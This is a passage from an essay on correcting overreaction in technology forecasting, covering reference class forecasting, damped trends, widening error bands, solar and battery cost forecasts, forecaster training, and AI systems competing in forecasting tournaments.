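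The warning could prove right even if every trend in capability continues. During the Internet boom, traffic grew as fast as sober forecasters expected, but many of the companies that carried it still went bankrupt because prices fell faster than traffic grew. AI companies face the same danger if several of them sell similar models.

Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. A company with annual sales of $30 billion that kept growing at that rate would have annual sales of $30 trillion after three years, roughly the size of the American economy. Revenue growth therefore has to slow sharply within a few years, whereas the length of task that a model can complete has no such obvious limit.

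A forecast that is five years early is a small error for someone interested in what AI will eventually do, but a cloud company that has borrowed to build data centres may find its bonds due and its chips obsolete before the profits arrive.

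## Tests of methods that correct overreaction

The 2022 tournament showed that lowering every bold forecast helps in some fields and hurts in others. Tests of a method for correcting overreaction therefore need to measure both how much error it removes when a surprise fades and how much it adds when a surprise starts a real trend.

### Moving a forecast towards a reference class

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, traced many extreme forecasts to a habit of making the prediction as extreme as the impression behind it. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of others will predict sales in the top 5%, even though book sales are very hard to predict.

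Their correction, which they published in 1979, has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how outcomes in it vary, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive forecast − class average)

Here r is the correlation between forecasts of this kind and their outcomes. It is 0 if the forecasts are useless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose young industries grow by 15% a year on average, and a forecaster who has just seen a striking success expects one of them to grow by 60%. If r is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 15 + 0.3 × (60 − 15) = 28.5%.

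Few forecasters know r, the correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that they estimate how often they could pick the better performer of two cases, double that share and subtract one. A forecaster who could pick the faster-growing of two industries 65% of the time has an r of about 0.3. The forecast's range should be √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, or about 95% as wide when r is 0.3, so a little knowledge of the case hardly reduces the uncertainty.

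The correction helps a great deal if the industry grows at an ordinary rate. At 15% a year, an industry doubles in five years, while the intuitive forecast implies 10.5 times its starting size and the corrected one 3.5 times. But if the industry does grow by 60% a year, the intuitive forecast is right and the corrected one is too low by a factor of three.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that their procedure would hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome, but argued that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. Denrell and Fang later found this pattern among economists. The argument is good when errors in both directions are equally harmful, but weaker for an investor who can lose only the stake and might gain a hundred times as much. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure.

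The main evidence since then comes from construction. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method called reference class forecasting. Planners find out how far costs exceeded estimates in a class of finished projects, then raise the new estimate by a matching amount. His figures for Britain's Department for Transport show how large an increase is needed for a given chance of staying within budget.

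| Project | Increase for a 50% chance | Increase for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

Consultants first used these figures in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated the cost at £255 million and added £64 million for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. The reference class implied a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Edinburgh eventually opened a single line, built to a different plan, for about £776 million. Because the plan changed, the final cost can't test the 2004 figures, but it gives little reason to think they were too high.

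Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected data on 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. On average, railways cost 40% more than planners had estimated and carried 34% fewer passengers, while dams cost 85% more. These errors did not shrink over time. The data are strong evidence that planners are too optimistic and that raising their cost estimates would have helped on average. They don't directly test corrected forecasts, but Flyvbjerg and Bester cite eight independent evaluations that they say confirm the method's accuracy.

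Some of the apparent optimism may come from selection, a possibility Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge. Governments tend to build the projects that look best on paper, and some of those look good only because their estimates were wrong by chance. The same thing can happen when forecasters single out the most exciting new technology, because some early results are exciting by luck.

For technology, the biggest weakness is the choice of class. When r is 0.3, the class average determines 70% of the corrected forecast. If the forecaster in the example had compared the industry with household appliances growing by 5% a year, the corrected forecast would have been 21.5%. With electronics growing by 40%, it would have been 46%. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies.

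When past cases are hard to compare directly, Kahneman and Tversky proposed comparing a different quantity. For two unrelated inventions, this could be the percentage by which each exceeded its budget instead of its cost. Likewise, someone forecasting sales of a new device could check how far earlier sales forecasts for new devices had missed, even if the devices had nothing else in common.

Reference class forecasting doesn't help if forecasters ignore the reference class. Flyvbjerg retells a story about Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight more years. The method also doesn't help when forecasters benefit from optimistic forecasts. Cities competing for railway money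 gain by understating costs, and the companies that hoped to build Space Shuttles had a similar interest.

### Damping a trend

When a forecast starts from a measured trend, the usual correction is damping. The forecaster keeps the recent trend but assumes that it will weaken by a fixed proportion each period:

forecast = latest value + trend × (d + d² + … + d^h)

Here h is the number of periods ahead, and d is a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.8, a trend of 10 a year adds 8 in the first year, 6.4 in the second and about 27 over five years, instead of 50. The total increase never exceeds 40, however far ahead the forecast goes.

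The evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on the same data. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Makridakis and Taleb, 2009) gives combined results for 4,004 series from the 1982 and 2000 competitions, most of them economic, financial or business data. The table shows average percentage errors.

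| Method | One period ahead | 18 periods ahead | All 18 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 11.7% | 24.6% | 17.9% |
| No change, adjusted for the season | 10.2% | 22.1% | 16.0% |
| Weighted average of recent values | 9.3% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
| Damped trend | 8.7% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| More elaborate statistical model (Box–Jenkins) | 9.2% | 19.8% | 14.2% |

About a third of the damped method's advantage over the no-change forecast came from using a trend, and the rest came from allowing for seasonal patterns and smoothing out noise. Makridakis and Taleb also report that damped trends were considerably more accurate than undamped ones, because real trends are often interrupted. For example, a sales trend may reverse when the business cycle turns.

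During the Internet boom, traffic grew about 9.6-fold a year in 1995 and 1996, an abnormally high rate. Extending that rate would have predicted an 880-fold increase over the next three years. Damping it with a d of 0.8 would have cut the prediction to about 80-fold, but traffic actually grew between 7-fold and 11-fold. Damping would have removed most of the error, but extending the older rate of one doubling a year would have been much more accurate, predicting an 8-fold increase.

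The competitions didn't test the long forecasts that matter most for technology. Their forecasts went no more than 18 periods ahead, and their data came mostly from established businesses and economies, where growth tends to rise and fall. Such data differ from the record of a technology whose cost falls steadily for forty years.

### A steady rate with widening error bands

Farmer and Lafond left the trend undamped and put the caution into the range around it. In the simplest version of their model, the typical squared error of a forecast for h years ahead is roughly

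K² × (h + h²/m)

where K is the usual size of one year's surprise and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term grows because surprises accumulate. The second grows faster because a small mistake in the trend repeats every year.

The full formula allows for surprises that partly carry over into the next year. Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. Over 33 years of data, their price had fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly surprises of about 15%. With these figures, the formula gives the following ranges, which should contain the actual price about two times in three.

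| Year | Central forecast, cents a watt | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 74 | 64–86 |
| 2018 | 50 | 31–80 |
| 2023 | 30 | 15–62 |
| 2030 | 15 | 5–42 |

The ranges matter when choosing between technologies. Suppose a rival source of power cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price never changed. Solar becomes cheaper in about 2024 on the central forecast, but the same formula gives only about a 72% chance that it is cheaper in 2030. Someone who looked only at the trend line would be nearly certain that it would be.

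When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past costs without the allowance for carried-over surprises, the expected squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones, so the ranges would have been too narrow.

Unlike damping, the method loses no accuracy when a trend continues at its old rate. It does badly when a trend ends, although its ranges allow for some breaks because the historical data contained them. It can't identify in advance which technologies will stop improving.

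### Experts and trend lines on the cost of energy

Cautious forecasts can be very wrong, as they were for solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections from models that economists use to study climate policy. On average, the projections had the cost of building solar plants falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling by as much as 6%. It actually fell by 15% a year.

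The table compares these rates with the simple methods, starting from a cost of 100 in 2010. The trend forecasts use the long-run decline of about 10% a year.

| Forecast | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|
| No change | 100 |
| Average projection (2.6% a year) | 77 |
| Trend with damping of 0.8 | 69 |
| Fastest projection (just under 6% a year) | above 54 |
| Undamped trend (10% a year) | 35 |
| Actual (15% a year) | 20 |

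Damping would have nearly doubled the forecast cost. Even the undamped trend was too pessimistic, by a factor of about 1.8.

Careless use of reference classes would have failed too. Way and colleagues note that, after inflation, the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. A forecaster who took zero as the class average and assumed an r of 0.3 would have cut solar's 10% annual cost decline to a forecast of 3%, close to the average projection. The class was defensible, but the r was far too low. A technology that has improved steadily for decades usually keeps improving steadily, so its rate is much easier to predict than the sales of a novel.

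The modellers were cautious because, without limits, their models showed cheap technologies spreading implausibly fast. They therefore capped how quickly solar could spread and set a minimum for its cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums. The modellers call their results projections and don't intend them as forecasts, but governments use them to plan, and the limits always pushed the results toward slower growth and higher costs.

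Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' past estimates of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from simple models that used only the data available at the time. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often. Both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost every technology.

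*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, includes a warning from one of the researchers that the study covered one period and related technologies. The six technologies benefited from the same wave of climate policy, so their results are closer to one observation than to six.

Experts have also been too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts in the 2022 tournament were far too hopeful about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Way and colleagues forecast falling costs for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, the machines that make this hydrogen. They found their method less accurate for electrolysers than for the other three because the record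 was short and erratic.

Fear of looking foolish may explain part of the experts' caution on solar. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, though solar costs had already fallen that fast. A forecaster who worries about ridicule will lower a bold forecast regardless of the evidence, which is a poor way to correct overreaction.

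Modellers may still be underestimating how far solar costs will fall. *Are we too pessimistic?*, a 2025 review by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues of 40 studies and more than 150 scenarios, found that most assumed the cost of large solar plants would fall ever more slowly, with little improvement after 2030. Many of the costs projected for 2050 were close to what builders already paid.

That verdict depends on a current cost of about $500 a kilowatt, which Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues give for the end of 2023. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports a figure of $667 for 2025 from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), whose data Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues also used. Inflation probably explains only part of the difference. The 2050 projections range from $160 to $630, so a higher current cost makes them look less pessimistic,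 but nobody can check them until 2050.

The decline in solar costs also appears to be slowing. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* puts the average cost of solar electricity at $44 a megawatt-hour, the same as in 2024. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that the agency thinks solar and onshore wind costs are levelling off.

If the slowdown lasts, the trend method will also have missed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The 2025 average is 4.4 cents, mostly from large plants, which are cheaper than home systems. It would have to fall about 15% a year to reach 2 cents by 2030. The paper's range for 2030 is 0.4 to 11 cents, which would include the actual cost even if there were no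 further progress.

One flat year is weak evidence of a plateau. If a technology's cost usually falls 10% a year but stays flat for one year, a forecaster who averages over 33 years will raise the expected cost five years later by about 12%. A forecaster who treats the flat year as the new trend will raise it by about 82%.

Battery storage, by contrast, cost less than forecast in 2025. PV Tech reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expected $93 a megawatt-hour, but the cost fell 27% in a year to $78. The firm's forecast for 2035 is $58, which implies a decline of only about 3% a year. That may be right, since one year of rapid decline doesn't establish a trend any more than one flat year does, but the forecast uses the same kind of damping that failed for solar.

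Trend methods need past data, which a new technology doesn't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues that may help. Experts rate only what they can judge well, which is how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site. The method then applies the learning rates of past technologies with similar ratings. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Three technologies is a small test, and someone who knows how solar turned out may rate its design differently from someone in 1990. But the method is a more principled way to choose a reference class than picking whichever technology seems similar.

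### Training, small updates and averaging

Most technology forecasts involve judgement as well as data. The best experiments on improving judgement come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments funded by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. Its researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course of less than an hour that taught them to look for comparison classes, average different estimates and revise their forecasts as news arrived.

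The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores. In the simplest version, the score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported that training improved these scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. A 10% improvement takes a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is roughly like giving an event that happens a probability of 58% instead of 55%. The gain is modest, but it took little effort. The experiment tested the whole course at once, so it can't show how much any single lesson helped.

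*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) analysed how participants changed their minds across more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended either to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

Weak evidence justifies only small changes in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and reads five independent reports, each 1.2 times as likely to appear if the event will happen than if it won't. The probability should rise to 55%, 59%, 63%, 67% and then 71%. Someone who ignores the first four reports and jumps to 90% on the fifth has underreacted four times and overreacted once.

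Atanasov and colleagues found that training made people's revisions smaller, and that this accounted for part of the training's effect on accuracy. This suggests that revising in small steps itself helps, and isn't just something skilled people happen to do. But small steps work badly when the news is strong. A report that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't should move a forecast from 50% to 91% at once, and a forecaster who always moves by a few points will take too long to get there.

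Averaging several people's forecasts removes the errors that they don't share. For any group, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If three people forecast growth of 20%, 40% and 60% and the outcome is 30%, their squared errors average 367. The average forecast is 40%, and its squared error is 100.

Suppose that all three have just watched the same Moon landing, and that each forecast is 20 points higher as a result. The variance is the same, so averaging removes the same amount, 267. But the squared error of the average rises from 100 to 900, because averaging can't remove an increase that all three forecasts share.

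The average of a group's forecasts can also be too cautious when each member has a different part of the news. To correct for this, researchers on the Good Judgment Project pushed the average probability away from 50%. One formula squares the odds, so that 70% becomes 84%. This improved accuracy on their questions, but it would make forecasts worse for a group whose members are all reacting to the same news.

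Skilled forecasters can go wrong when a trend is real, as superforecasters did when they underrated AI in the 2022 tournament. They had learned on short-range questions, where dramatic change is rare. There is no comparable experiment on twenty-year forecasts.

### AI systems as forecasters

By mid-2026, AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on short questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviews the evidence from the forecasting website Metaculus. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI system came third. Partway through the summer tournament, the top ten included two of the ten best humans from spring and two AI systems.

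On a longer-running Metaculus scale, professional forecasters scored about 36. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July and gain 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in about six months. This estimate is itself a trend extrapolation. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect the gains to stop near the human level, because they think much of the remaining error in forecasting political events is pure chance.

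The post also repeats some spectacular claims, including that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a betting market in seven months. The blogger believes these claims, and they may well be true. But a conference on prediction markets attracts people whose systems won, so we can't judge a typical system from their stories.

Little of this evidence bears on technology. The blogger asked two AI systems for the chance that colds in the United States would halve by 2040, a goal that some philanthropists had just announced. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The first answer took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. One of its arguments was a base rate, the failure of fifty years of work on vaccines. The close agreement is reassuring about consistency, but systems, like people, can share an error when they read the same websites.

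The blogger trusted the systems less on unusual questions. The systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a treaty between the United States and China that would slow down AI and use cryptography to check compliance. The blogger, who supports such a treaty, rejected these forecasts, arguing that AI systems have not proved themselves on this kind of question, then admitted that rejecting them looked bad.

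Testing long-range forecasts against past data is hard when the forecaster is an AI. Farmer and Lafond could make forecasts as if it were 1990 because their formula used only the numbers they gave it. A language model trained on recent text has already been trained on how cheap solar power became, and telling it to ignore that information doesn't work. Researchers would have to train a model only on text from before the forecast date, or wait twenty years to check its forecasts.

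AI systems have already made these methods cheaper. A forecaster can now get a reference class, a base rate and an independent estimate within minutes, for less than the cost of lunch. In a Metaculus survey of people who had built forecasting systems for its autumn 2025 tournament, winners whose systems explicitly calculated base rates tended to score higher than other winners. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits what the training experiments taught people to do.

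### A procedure for a fresh surprise

Someone who has just seen a striking success and has to forecast what follows could work through these steps.

| Step | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the forecast you would have made the day before, separately for whether the technology works, when it arrives, who will buy it and what it changes. | No direct test, though people who judge all four together risk treating proof that a device works as proof that it will sell. |
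| 2. If there is a record of 15 years or more, extend the average rate over the whole record, with a range that widens each year. | Tested up to 20 years ahead, on 53 technologies chosen because their costs had fallen. |
| 3. If there is no such record, choose two or three reference classes before looking up their averages, and make a forecast from each. | Well supported for the costs of building projects, and barely tested for new technologies. |
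| 4. Move the intuitive forecast towards each class average, using an estimate of r. | Sound statistics, but forecasters usually have to guess r. |
| 5. Damp the trend only if the market is mature or the ceiling is known. | Damping worked on 4,004 mostly business series over 18 periods, and would have failed badly for solar power. The rule for when to use it is untested. |
| 6. Collect estimates from people with different information before they talk to each other, and average them. | Well tested on questions that last months. |
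| 7. Revise often, by a little for weak evidence and a lot for strong evidence. | Frequent small revisions went with accuracy in tournaments. Laboratory experiments support matching the size to the evidence. |
| 8. Record every forecast and its result. | Weather forecasters, who see results daily, are well calibrated. Nobody gets such quick feedback on a new industry. |

Nobody has tested the steps together, and they can conflict. A technology with five years of rapid progress has too short a record for step 2, while step 3 may lower the forecast a lot. Reporting both forecasts is more honest than averaging them, because the gap shows how much depends on whether the progress lasts.

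A researcher could test the procedure on Farmer and Lafond's original 66 technologies, including the 13 they dropped. The researcher would apply it to only the first five years of data for each technology, then compare the result with a plain trend line and a no-change forecast. The dropped technologies are the important part of the test because caution should improve the forecasts for them.
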